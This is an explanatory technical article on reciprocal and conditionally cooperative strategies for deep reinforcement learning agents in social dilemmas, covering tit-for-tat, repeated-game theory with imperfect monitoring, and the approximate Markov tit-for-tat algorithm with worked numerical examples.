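# Reciprocal and conditionally cooperative strategies for deep reinforcement learning agents

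## Why tit-for-tat does not carry over directly to complex games

A social dilemma is a game in which everyone does better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection, but each player can gain by defecting on a cooperator. Managing a shared fishery and keeping the air clean are examples. One long-studied strategy is conditional cooperation, cooperating only while the partner's conduct, or the results, pass some test. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to build conditional cooperation into deep reinforcement learning agents, programs whose neural networks learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

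Tit-for-tat, the best-known conditionally cooperative strategy, is a rule for a game with only two moves, cooperate and defect. Newer deep reinforcement learning agents play games in which they walk around a grid or hit a ball, and no single move in these games is labeled "cooperate".

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) gives the usual payoffs. If both cooperate, each gets 3 (the reward, R), and if both defect, each gets 1 (the punishment, P). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (the temptation, T) and the cooperator gets 0 (the sucker's payoff, S). Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players who meet once both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by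 cooperating.

Repetition changes the problem, provided the players do not know which round is the last. (If they know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the start.) Axelrod, a political scientist, invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated games. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat won. It cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever its partner did in the round before. It also won a second tournament, whose 63 entrants all knew the results of the first. Five rounds against different partners go like this:

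| Partner | Tit-for-tat's moves | Partner's moves | Tit-for-tat's total | Partner's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperates | C C C C C | C C C C C | 15 | 15 |
| Always defects | C D D D D | D D D D D | 0+1+1+1+1 = 4 | 5+1+1+1+1 = 9 |
| Another tit-for-tat | C C C C C | C C C C C | 15 | 15 |

Tit-for-tat never scores more than its partner in a match, but it does well over a tournament because a partner earns 15 by cooperating with it and only 9 by defecting (last column).

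Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is nice, meaning that it never defects first; the eight nice entries in the tournament took the top eight places. It is provokable, since it answers a defection at once. Axelrod had expected that players should be slow to anger, and was surprised that responding quickly did better, because a delay lets the partner conclude that defecting is worthwhile. It is forgiving, since it resumes cooperating after one cooperative move from the partner. It is clear, so a partner can work out what it is doing and adapt.

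Tit-for-tat has done less well in later tournaments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, it came fourteenth out of fifty in the anniversary tournament that most closely replicated Axelrod's, behind more complicated rules that adapt to the opponent. A small neural network trained against a large library of strategies would have beaten it in either of Axelrod's tournaments. These results most weaken the case for clarity, but designers of learning agents still use all four properties as their specification.

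Two common relatives of tit-for-tat are grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov. Grim trigger cooperates until its partner defects, then defects forever. Pavlov repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. If one of two Pavlov players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and cooperate in the one after. But against a constant defector, Pavlov alternates between defecting and cooperating, so the defector exploits it every other round.

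Two tit-for-tat players form a Nash equilibrium if the game is likely enough to continue after each round. In a Nash equilibrium, each strategy is a best response to the other, meaning that no other strategy would do better against it. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, write that two tit-for-tat players are not an equilibrium, because the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate always. Always cooperating is a best response, but tit-for-tat is an equally good one, since it produces the same unbroken cooperation against tit-for-tat. Suppose the game continues with probability *p* after each round. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns 3/(1−*p*) on average, constant defection earns 5 + *p*/(1−*p*), and alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5/(1−*p*²). Cooperation does at least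 as well as both alternatives when *p* is at least 2/3, and the pair is then a Nash equilibrium.

A tit-for-tat pair generally lacks the stronger property of subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to remain best responses after any history of play, including histories they would never produce themselves. If one player defects by accident, the other must retaliate, the first retaliates in turn, and the two alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5. The player who was defected against would usually do better to ignore the accident and go back to 3 a round. *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kalai, Samet and Stanford, 1988) derived the exact condition under which a tit-for-tat pair is subgame perfect. The payoffs and the weight on the future must satisfy a precise relation, which requires among other things that T + S equal R +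 P. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two sums are 5 and 4, so the condition fails however much the players value the future.

This is a smaller problem for someone building an agent than it sounds. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that Axelrod asked which strategy one player should adopt against partners it does not control, and that a strategy can be a good answer to that question without forming a perfect equilibrium with a copy of itself.

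### Markov games

The usual model for richer games is the Markov game, which moves through a series of states. In each state the players choose actions, and the state and actions determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in every state.

The value function V gives the total reward that a player can expect from a state onwards if both players follow given policies, with later rewards usually discounted. The Q-function gives the same total for a player who first takes a particular action and then follows the policy. The difference between two Q-values is therefore how much more total reward the player can expect from one action than from the other. Best responses and Nash equilibria are defined as before, with policies in place of strategies and values in place of payoffs.

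Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperative policies as those that maximise the sum of the two players' values. They call a Markov game a social dilemma if no pair of cooperative policies forms an equilibrium, so a partner can always profit at the expense of a player who commits to cooperating. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) relate this definition to the original Prisoner's Dilemma. They take a more cooperative and a less cooperative policy, compute the long-run payoffs of the four pairings, and check that these satisfy T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S.

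The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma fits this model if the state records the previous round's moves. Without that record, a policy that sees only the present state cannot respond to what the other player did. For example, an agent that has no memory and acts only on the current screen image cannot reward earlier cooperation unless the image shows some trace of it.

### Coins, the Pong Player's Dilemma and Cleanup

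Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced Coins, a game for two players on a 5×5 board where coins of two colours appear from time to time. A player gets 1 point for walking over any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Their combined score is highest when each collects only its own colour, but each always has an incentive to take every coin. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the game with a different rule for when coins appear, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

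The Pong Player's Dilemma is the Atari game Pong with altered rewards. A player who scores gets a reward of 1, and the opponent loses 2. Each point lowers their combined reward, so players cooperate by keeping the ball in play. Agents must learn this from the pixels on the screen.

Eccles and colleagues used five agents in Cleanup, a game in which an agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects. Apples grow in one part of the map, and a river in another part gradually fills with waste. Apple growth slows as waste builds up and stops above a certain level. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and begins just above that level, so an agent has to clean the river before any apples can grow. Cleaning earns no points, so each agent would rather wait near the apples while the others clean. Each agent sees only part of the map, and agents can fine one another.

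### What breaks

An agent playing tit-for-tat must be able to tell whether its partner's last move was cooperative. In the game Coins, the moves are up, down, left and right, and a single step may lead towards the player's own coin, the partner's coin, or neither. Only a run of steps amounts to cooperating or defecting. A second difficulty, which Wang and colleagues stress, is that a policy may be more or less cooperative, while the Prisoner's Dilemma allows only two choices. An agent that takes one wrong coin in ten is hard to classify as either a cooperator or a defector.

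An agent cannot reliably detect defection by comparing its partner's actions with those of a model cooperator, because two perfectly cooperative players can take different routes to the same coin. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this approach with a grim trigger agent that learned a cooperative policy and switched permanently to defection the first time its partner's action differed from that policy. In Coins, two such agents earned an average of 2 points each, the same as two outright defectors, because harmless differences triggered the punishment almost at once. Two unconditional cooperators earned 68. Lerer and Peysakhovich's alternative, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), evaluates an action by its forecast effect on rewards.

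Tit-for-tat is also hard to apply when harm is delayed. In Cleanup, an agent that neglects the river harms the others only later, when the apples stop growing, and by then several agents may share the blame. Copying the partner's last move makes little sense when the harm appears hundreds of moves after the behavior that caused it.

The partner may also be partly out of sight. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, identify this as a weakness of tit-for-tat, which requires an agent to observe its partner's actions perfectly and to understand their consequences perfectly. An agent that can't do both has to estimate whether its partner is cooperating, and will sometimes mistake cooperation for defection or defection for cooperation.

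The last difficulty is that an agent may play only one game with its partner. The folk theorem, the classical result that threats about future play can sustain cooperation, applies to repeated games, where players can punish in one repetition what happened in an earlier one. Lerer and Peysakhovich study an agent that can train for any length of time but then meets an unknown partner only once, so any punishment or return to cooperation has to happen within that single game.

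### Training a cooperative and a defecting policy

If a game has no "cooperate" and "defect" moves, a designer can train a policy for each. The standard method is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself or against agents that learn alongside it. Lerer and Peysakhovich run self-play twice with different rewards. In the selfish run, each agent receives only its own reward and treats the other as part of the environment. This produces the defecting policy, which also serves as the punishment. In the cooperative run, each agent receives the sum of both players' rewards, which produces the cooperative policy.

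Cooperative training is technically easier than selfish training. Both agents maximize the same reward, so training is like having one controller move both players, and the usual convergence guarantees of reinforcement learning apply. Selfish training has no such guarantee in general, though it worked in these games. In Coins, over 100 training runs, selfish agents learned to take coins of every colour, while cooperative agents learned to take only coins of their own colour. In the Pong game, over 18 runs, selfish agents competed for points, while cooperative agents hit the ball gently to each other.

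The method assumes that summed reward is a sensible measure of cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich defend this assumption for symmetric games like these, but note that people also care about how the gains are divided. The method also assumes that cooperative policies are interchangeable, so that one agent's way of cooperating works with a partner's, even if the two were trained in separate runs.

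Ordinary selfish self-play tends to end in defection because, early in training, neither agent punishes defection or rewards cooperation, so each gains by defecting. Policies that sustain cooperation help an agent only once both agents have them, and when there are many possible policies, far more starting points lead to constant defection than to sustained cooperation.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, under conditions meant to favour cooperation. Their agents could remember the previous round, so they could have learned tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay/lose-shift. Play began as if both agents had just cooperated, and games lasted 20 rounds on average. Cooperation emerged reliably only when the temptation payoff was so low that cooperating was the better move whatever the other player did, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma.

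### Scoring a strategy

With both policies in hand, the four pairings can be played out and the results compared with the original payoff table. These are the average points that an agent earned in Coins:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 68 | −56 |
| Agent defects | 109 | 2 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between whole policies, with T = 109, R = 68, P = 2 and S = −56. To judge other strategies in such a game, Lerer and Peysakhovich use three measures, and Peysakhovich and Lerer adopt them too:

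- **SelfMatch** is what a strategy earns against a copy of itself.
- **Safety** is what it earns against a defector, minus what a defector earns against a defector. A large negative number means that defectors can exploit it.
- **IncentC** is what its partner earns by always cooperating, minus what the partner earns by always defecting. A positive number means that the partner does better to cooperate.

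In the five-round example above, tit-for-tat has a SelfMatch of 15, a Safety of 4 − 5 = −1 and an IncentC of 15 − 9 = 6. Against a defector, it scores one point less than it would by always defecting. Its partner scores six points more by always cooperating than by always defecting.

The two trained policies in Coins do much worse. Unconditional cooperation has the highest SelfMatch, at 68, but its Safety is −58 and its IncentC is −41, because the partner gains by exploiting it. Unconditional defection has a Safety of 0 by definition, a SelfMatch of 2 and an IncentC of −58, since a partner who cooperates with a defector loses heavily. The same pattern holds in the Pong game, where cooperation scores −1 on SelfMatch, −18 on Safety and −14 on IncentC, and defection scores −7, 0 and −19. The grim trigger agent that compared actions performed almost identically to the defector in both games.

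## What repeated-game theory says about punishment when behaviour is seen imperfectly

Long before deep reinforcement learning existed, economists studied cartels and business partnerships in which no member sees exactly what the others did. They asked how patient the members must be, and how long a punishment must last, for cooperation to survive.

### The folk theorem

Punishment deters only players who care about the future. The discount factor δ measures how much they care: it is the value now of one point next round, and it enters the sums just as the probability of another round does. Against grim trigger, as against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation is worth 3/(1−δ) and constant defection 5 + δ/(1−δ), with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Multiplying each total by 1−δ turns it into an average per round, and cooperating is at least as good when

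3 ≥ 5(1−δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2.

Tit-for-tat's threshold of 2/3 is higher because its partner can also alternate between defecting and making up, which grim trigger does not allow.

The folk theorem extends this reasoning to every repeated game. It uses the minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold someone who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, since a player can always defect. The classical version, in Fudenberg and Maskin's (1986) *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, covers any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give each player more than their minimax payoff. If the players are patient enough, some Nash equilibrium yields those averages.

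The theorem allows many equilibria. In one, both players cooperate every round. In another, one player defects every other round while its partner always cooperates, for average payoffs of about 4 and 1.5. Constant defection is also an equilibrium. The theorem therefore shows that self-interested players can sustain cooperation, but it gives no reason to expect that they will, or that their cooperation will be fair.

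The simplest proof of the folk theorem has the other players hold a deviator to the minimax payoff forever. But punishing can hurt the punishers, who may prefer not to do it, in which case the threat is not credible. James Friedman's earlier version avoids this problem by having players revert to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, where no player gains by deviating alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that equilibrium is mutual defection, which is also the harshest punishment available.

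Other games allow harsher punishments, and Fudenberg and Maskin showed how to make these credible. If either of two players deviates, each holds the other to the minimax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the original plan. Deviating during the punishment restarts the count, so both players do better by completing it. With three or more players this can fail. In one of their examples all three players always receive the same payoff, so nobody can reward the punishers without also rewarding the culprit, and no subgame perfect equilibrium gives a payoff below 1/4 even though the minimax payoff is 0. Their theorem for larger groups requires payoffs that can vary separately for each player.

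Fudenberg and Maskin also studied games with a known last round, where cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma unravels from the end. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is "crazy", meaning committed to punishing even when doing so is against their interest, then a long enough finite game can sustain nearly the same payoffs as an infinitely repeated one.

Coins and Cleanup are Markov games, which economists call stochastic games. *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extends the folk theorem to them. Players in a stochastic game have more ways to deviate, because an action changes the state as well as the payoffs, but the theorem still holds for very patient players. It is relevant to agents that meet only once, since a single long game can leave time for both punishment and a return to cooperation.

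Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, proved a version of the folk theorem in which players see only noisy public signals of what others did. The proof requires that no single player can trap the game in some of its states, so that the present state matters little to the distant future. A fishery that one boat can empty for good breaks this condition, because no later punishment can bring back the fish.

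### Green and Porter's cartel

In the grim trigger calculation, punishment never happens, because each player can see that the other is cooperating and the threat of punishment is enough to sustain cooperation. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that this changes when players see only an imperfect signal of each other's behaviour.

In one model, firms have agreed to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price but not what the others produced. The price also moves with demand, which nobody observes directly, so a low price could mean cheating or weak demand. If the price falls below an agreed trigger level, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, whatever prices do during that time, and then restrict output again. A firm that secretly overproduces earns more immediately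 but makes a return to competition more likely. Each firm keeps to its share if the extra profit from producing slightly more exactly balances the expected loss from that higher risk.

In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, but price wars still break out because demand sometimes falls. Each firm can work out that keeping to the agreement is in the others' interest, so it knows that weak demand caused the low price. The firms fight the price war anyway, because if low prices had no consequences, overproducing would be profitable and the agreement would collapse.

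Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices, a 2.5% chance each week that the price falls below the trigger, and ten-week price wars, which works out to about one price war a year. These figures are close to Robert Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. In this model price wars keep a cartel together, though observers had usually taken them as evidence that it was falling apart.

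Porter also found that a cartel does best by aiming for somewhat less than the full monopoly profit. Its members then have less to gain by cheating, so rarer or shorter price wars are enough to deter it.

### A worked example: how long to punish

The same scheme works in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose δ is 0.95 and neither player sees the other's move. Both see a public signal, good or bad, which is bad with probability 0.1 if both cooperated and 0.5 if one defected. The players cooperate until a bad signal appears, defect for K rounds while ignoring further signals, then start again.

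Let V be the total discounted payoff to each player during cooperation, and W the total at the start of a punishment. For K = 4,

V = 3 + 0.95 × (0.9V + 0.1W)

W = 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴V = 3.710 + 0.8145V.

Substituting W into the first equation gives V = 3.352 + 0.9324V, so V is about 49.58 and W about 44.09. Each player therefore loses 5.49 points when a bad signal occurs. Multiplying V by 1−δ, or 0.05, gives the average payoff, 2.48 a round.

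Now suppose that one player defects once. It gains 2 points, earning 5 where it would have earned 3, and raises the probability of a bad signal by 0.4. The expected cost, which falls in the next round, is 0.95 × 0.4 × 5.49 = 2.08. That is slightly more than 2, so defecting does not pay. During a punishment nobody wants to deviate either, since cooperating with a defector earns 0 where defecting earns 1. The same steps for other values of K give these results:

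| Rounds of punishment | Gain from one defection | Expected cost of one defection | Does it deter? | Average payoff if both follow the plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1.71 | No | 2.57 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.08 | Yes | 2.48 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.40 | Yes | 2.40 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.46 | Yes | 2.13 |
| For ever | 2 | 5.24 | Yes | 1.69 |

The shortest punishment that deters defection lasts four rounds. A longer one lowers payoffs unnecessarily, because when both players follow the strategy, every bad signal that triggers punishment is a false alarm that marks a cooperator as a defector. With K = 4, the players cooperate for ten rounds on average and then defect for four. Grim trigger, the strongest deterrent in the table, loses most of the gains from cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich's grim trigger agents in Coins were an extreme case of this loss.

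Greater patience does not remove the waste. Defecting gains a player 2 points and raises the probability of a bad signal by only 0.4, so to deter defection, a bad signal must reduce that player's future payoffs by at least 2/0.4 = 5 points in present value. Cooperators still get a bad signal in one round out of ten, so they lose at least half a point a round on average. No scheme in which both players cooperate and then lose equally after a bad signal can average more than 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 points a round.

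### Better evidence and better-aimed punishment

Roy Radner's review strategies reduce false alarms by judging a batch of rounds together. With the signals above, 20 rounds of cooperation produce two bad signals on average, and 20 rounds of defection by one player produce ten. If the players punish only after six or more bad signals, a cooperative pair fails the review about 1% of the time, and a constant defector passes it about 2% of the time.

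Reviews are poor at detecting small offences. A single defection in the batch raises the chance of failing from about 1.1% to 2.2%. At a δ of 0.95, even permanent defection after a failed review lowers the defector's payoff by at most 40 points, so a single defection would gain 2 points and lose less than half a point in expectation. This review would need a δ of roughly 0.99 or higher to deter a single defection.

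Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, made it much easier to find the best equilibrium. Searching strategies directly is impractical because a strategy for an endless game has to cover every possible history. They instead treat each round as a one-shot game in which a player's payoff is what it earns now plus a promised future payoff that depends on the signal. They call a set of payoffs self-generating if players can obtain each one by acting in their own interest now, with every promised payoff drawn from the same set. Every payoff in a self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff.

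They also proved a "bang-bang" property: promised future payoffs need only come from the extreme points of the set of equilibrium payoffs. In the worked example, the players could make a public random draw after each bad signal, switch to permanent defection with probability 0.175, and otherwise carry on as before. This probability is just high enough to deter a single defection, and the average payoff is 2.5, the most that shared punishment allows.

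The loss comes from punishing both players, which is unavoidable in the example because a bad signal is equally likely whichever player defected. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994) shows that if public signals can distinguish one player's deviation from another's, patient players can sustain any payoffs that are better for everyone than an equilibrium of the one-shot game. An economist's notes on the paper, *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2005), give the rule of thumb that almost every game meets this condition if it has at least as many public outcomes as any two players have actions between them. For the Prisoner's Dilemma that means four, and the worked example has two.

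When the signal suggests which player defected, the punishment can transfer payoff from that player to the other. Suppose the blamed player cooperates for a few rounds while its partner defects. They earn 0 and 5 in each of those rounds, so together they lose 1 point per round compared with mutual cooperation, whereas mutual defection would lose them 4. The blamed player will accept this only if refusing leads to something worse. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin say that Green and Porter's cartel is inefficient only because its firms treat one another symmetrically. Green and Porter's assumptions ruled out other arrangements, because firms that sell identical goods at one market price cannot punish one firm alone.

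### Private signals

All these schemes depend on public signals, because the players must start and stop punishing together. But often each player has only a private signal of the other's behaviour. In George Stigler's account of secret price cutting, for example, firms do not see their rivals' prices or sales.

Suppose that players A and B use the four-round punishment, but each sees a private signal that is bad with probability 0.1 if the other cooperated and 0.5 if it defected. After the first round, A gets a bad signal. A knows that B had no reason to defect, so the signal is almost certainly a false alarm, and B has probably seen a good signal and will cooperate again. If A punishes now, it defects on a cooperator and may well set off a punishment by B, so the threat that deters B from defecting also deters A from punishing. But if A ignores its bad signals, B can defect without being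 punished. In later rounds, each player has to guess what the other has seen, and what the other thinks it has seen. The method of Abreu and colleagues no longer applies directly because the players do not share a view of where they are in the game.

*Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) studied strategies that make these guesses unnecessary. In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's strategy remains a best response whatever the other player has privately seen. Two earlier papers, one by Michele Piccione and one by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, had found such strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma. They make the partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every round.

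The private signals above allow an example, if δ rises slightly to 0.96. Each player follows a machine with two states:

- In the cooperative state it cooperates. After a bad signal it moves to the defecting state with probability 5/6.
- In the defecting state it defects. After a good signal it returns to the cooperative state with probability 5/12.

If B is in the cooperative state, A averages 2.5 from then on whether it cooperates or defects. Defecting earns A 2 more points immediately, but it also makes B more likely to change state, which lowers A's expected later payoff by the same amount. If B is in the defecting state, A averages 2.25 either way. A therefore does not need to know B's state and loses nothing by following the same machine, which makes B indifferent too. Generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes overlooks a defection, relies on a similar balance.

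Ely and colleagues show that belief-free strategies support a large set of payoffs but give a full folk theorem in few games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma, even as the noise vanishes. They also report that Hitoshi Matsushima proved the folk theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma with barely informative private signals by adding a review phase, provided the two players' signals are independent.

The other limit is that the partner is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. A partner that always defects against the machine above does just as well as one that always cooperates, so the machine's IncentC, the partner's gain from cooperating, is exactly 0. Heller proved in *Instability of belief-free equilibria* that these equilibria are not robust to small changes in how opponents may behave, and that essentially none of them is evolutionarily stable. This is a poor property for an agent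 that will meet unfamiliar partners.

### Algorithms that compute equilibria

The folk theorem also gives a way to compute equilibria, which is to find an outcome that both players prefer to what they can secure alone and add threats that enforce it. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, turned this into an efficient algorithm for two-player games given as a payoff table, where players care about their long-run average payoff. The resulting strategies need only finitely many internal states.

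In 2008 Munoz de Cote and Littman, in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, did the same for Markov games that two players play over and over. Listing every policy in a table is impossible here, so their algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. For each player, it solves a version of the game in which the other player tries only to hurt it. This gives the payoff that the player can guarantee itself, and the attack that holds it to that payoff.
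2. It then treats the two players as a single controller that maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs, and adjusts the weights by a kind of binary search. The target is the egalitarian point, where the player who gains less over its guaranteed payoff gains as much as possible.
3. If no single joint policy reaches that point, the players alternate between two policies from one round to the next, where a round is one complete play of the game.
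4. The attacks from step 1 serve as threats against a player who departs from the plan. If the game offers no mutual gain, both players simply defend themselves.

The egalitarian point need not be the outcome with the highest summed reward, which is what Lerer and Peysakhovich train their cooperative policy to reach. The threat also differs, because it minimises the partner's payoff, whereas their defecting policy is trained to increase the agent's own.

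*Solving Stochastic Games* (Dermed and Isbell, 2009) approximated the whole set of payoffs that players can achieve in a stochastic game, but the approach does not extend easily to groups. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium of a repeated game with three players is as hard as finding one in a two-player one-shot game, a problem for which computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm.

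Unlike the design of a single good agent, Littman's algorithms change policies between repetitions of the game, so a player who cheats in one play of a grid game suffers for it in the next. An agent that meets its partner for only one play cannot respond this way.

The algorithms also produce a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, and both players have to adopt them. The designer of one agent controls only that agent, and its partner may use a different trigger, punish for a different length of time or never punish at all. Green and Porter had earlier faced the same problem with firms. They thought their scheme was too complicated for a cartel to arrive at by chance, and assumed that the firms had made an explicit agreement.

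## Judging each action by its forecast effect: approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich released amTFT in 2017 and revised it in 2018. They built it for a designer who controls only one of the agents. An amTFT agent starts by cooperating and keeps a running estimate of how much its partner has gained by defecting. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the agent defects for a limited time and then cooperates again. Green and Porter's cartel also used a trigger and a punishment of fixed length, but its trigger was a market price, which could fall even if no firm had cheated. The trigger in amTFT is a forecast of one partner's gain from its own actions.

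### Why the partner's gain is the test

Two good cooperators can make different moves, so Lerer and Peysakhovich argue that an agent should classify its partner's action by its value to the partner. The action is a defection if it is worth more to the partner than the cooperative action would have been, assuming both players cooperate from then on.

In Coins, two equally short routes to the partner's own coin have the same value, so neither counts as a defection. If the partner instead takes a coin of the agent's colour, it gains a point that a cooperator would have passed up, and the value test detects this gain whichever route the partner took.

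The value test also measures how much a partner gains from an action, while an action comparison shows only whether the partner defected. The gain is in the same units as the loss from a punishment, so the agent can make the punishment large enough to cancel the gain. This helps with the partly cooperative partners that Wang and colleagues worried about. The agent doesn't need to label a partner that takes one wrong coin in ten as a cooperator or a defector, because that partner's gains add up more slowly than an outright defector's.

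The test leaves out the harm to the agent itself. When the partner steals a coin, amTFT records the thief's gain of 1 point but not the owner's loss of 2. This is enough to deter a self-interested partner once the punishment takes away more points than the theft gained. But if a partner does harm without gaining by it, for example because of a fault in its training, amTFT adds nothing to the total and goes on cooperating.

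### The algorithm

Before the game, the designer runs self-play twice, as described earlier, to get a pair of cooperative policies and a pair of defecting policies. Each pair covers both players' positions. The agent needs the partner's half of the cooperative pair as well as its own, because it has to know what a cooperative partner would have done. Play then goes as follows:

1. The agent follows its cooperative policy, with a running total W that starts at 0.
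2. After each of the partner's actions, it computes the debit. This is the partner's Q-value for the action it took minus its Q-value for the action that the cooperative policy would have chosen. Both Q-values assume that the two players follow the cooperative policies afterwards.
3. It adds the debit to W.
4. If W exceeds a threshold T (a setting unrelated to the temptation payoff), it works out a punishment length k. This is the smallest number of steps for which the partner loses more than α times what it gained, where α is a setting greater than 1. The partner's loss is the difference between cooperating throughout and k steps of mutual defection followed by cooperation.
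5. It follows its defecting policy for k steps, sets W back to 0 and returns to step 1.

Adding up the debits makes sense because step 2 assumes that cooperation resumes at the next step. Each debit compares one action with the cooperative one under that assumption, so the debits for a series of actions add up to roughly what the partner gained from the whole series. For example, if the partner walks three squares out of its way to take the agent's coin, the steps away from its own next coin produce small negative debits, the theft produces a positive one, and the sum is roughly the net profit from the detour.

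The threshold T keeps the agent from reacting to every small error in its estimates. With this threshold, the agent also never punishes a partner whose gains add up to less than T. Raising T makes false alarms rarer but lets the partner gain more without punishment.

### How long the punishment lasts

This example of step 4 uses the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a discount factor of 0.95, an α of 1.2 and a threshold low enough for one defection to cross it. A partner that defects on a cooperator gets 5 points instead of 3. Both players are then assumed to cooperate, so later payoffs don't change and the debit is 2. The punishment must therefore reduce the partner's payoff by more than 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 points. In each round of mutual defection, the partner gets 1 point instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

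| Rounds of punishment | Partner's loss | More than 2.4? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 2 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.9 | Yes |
| 3 | 3.9 + 0.9025 × 2 = 5.7 | Yes |

The agent therefore defects for two rounds. Discounting the losses back to the round of the offence, one round earlier, lowers them to 1.9, 3.7 and 5.4, but two rounds are still enough. The worked example in the previous section needed four rounds at the same discount factor because a defection there raised the chance of punishment by only 0.4. The amTFT calculation assumes that the debit measures the offence correctly. With an α of 1.2, the agent can underestimate the partner's gain by up to a sixth and still punish enough.

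Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation after one cooperative move by the partner, but amTFT keeps defecting until the k rounds of punishment are over, even if the partner cooperates. A partner that cooperates during the punishment earns 0 when it could have earned 1.

A fixed punishment can also set off an echo between two amTFT agents. Suppose that A punishes B by mistake, with the settings above. B is cooperating, so it registers A's first defection as a gain of 2 and starts a two-round punishment of its own, one round behind A's. When A returns to cooperation, B has one round of punishment left, which A in turn registers as a defection:

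| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | D | D | C | D | D | C |
| B | C | D | D | C | D | D |

The pattern repeats forever and gives each agent an average of 2 points a round, whereas two tit-for-tat players average 2.5 after the same accident.

The 2018 paper has two errors here that affect implementation. It reverses the sign of the inequality that defines k. The correct condition is the one in step 4, that the partner must lose more than α times its gain. The pseudocode is also inconsistent, since it computes k from α times W, the partner's gain, but sets the punishment counter from α times T, the threshold.

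The two versions can give different punishments. In the example above, let T be 1. One defection raises W to 2, so α × W is 2.4 and the agent punishes for two rounds. If the agent uses T instead, α × T is 1.2, and one round of mutual defection reduces the partner's payoff by more than that, so the agent punishes for only one round. The partner then earns 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.95 over the two rounds by defecting and 3 + 0.95 × 3 = 5.85 by cooperating, so it does better by defecting. The punishment reliably deters the partner only if the agent bases it on W.

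### Estimating the debit

With a Q-function learned from self-play, the debit could be computed with a single subtraction, but Lerer and Peysakhovich found it hard to make the learned function accurate enough. An agent can choose a good move if its Q-function ranks the actions correctly. The debit is harder to get right because it is a small difference between two large numbers. A cooperator in Coins collects about 68 points in a game and a stolen coin is worth 1, so a 2% error in the forecast for a whole game is larger than the theft. Small errors also accumulate in W. If the network overrates a harmless habit of the partner's by 0.05 points at every step, W passes a threshold of 1 after 21 steps.

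Their solution is to simulate the game during play. After the partner acts, the agent uses a copy of the game to run rollouts, which are simulated continuations from the current state:

1. In B of the rollouts, the partner takes the action that it actually took.
2. In another B rollouts, it takes the action that its cooperative policy would have chosen.
3. After that one action, both simulated players follow the cooperative policies.
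4. The debit is the partner's average total reward over the rollouts with the actual action, minus its average over those with the cooperative action.

The agent can find k the same way, by simulating punishments of different lengths and comparing the partner's total reward with what the partner would get from unbroken cooperation.

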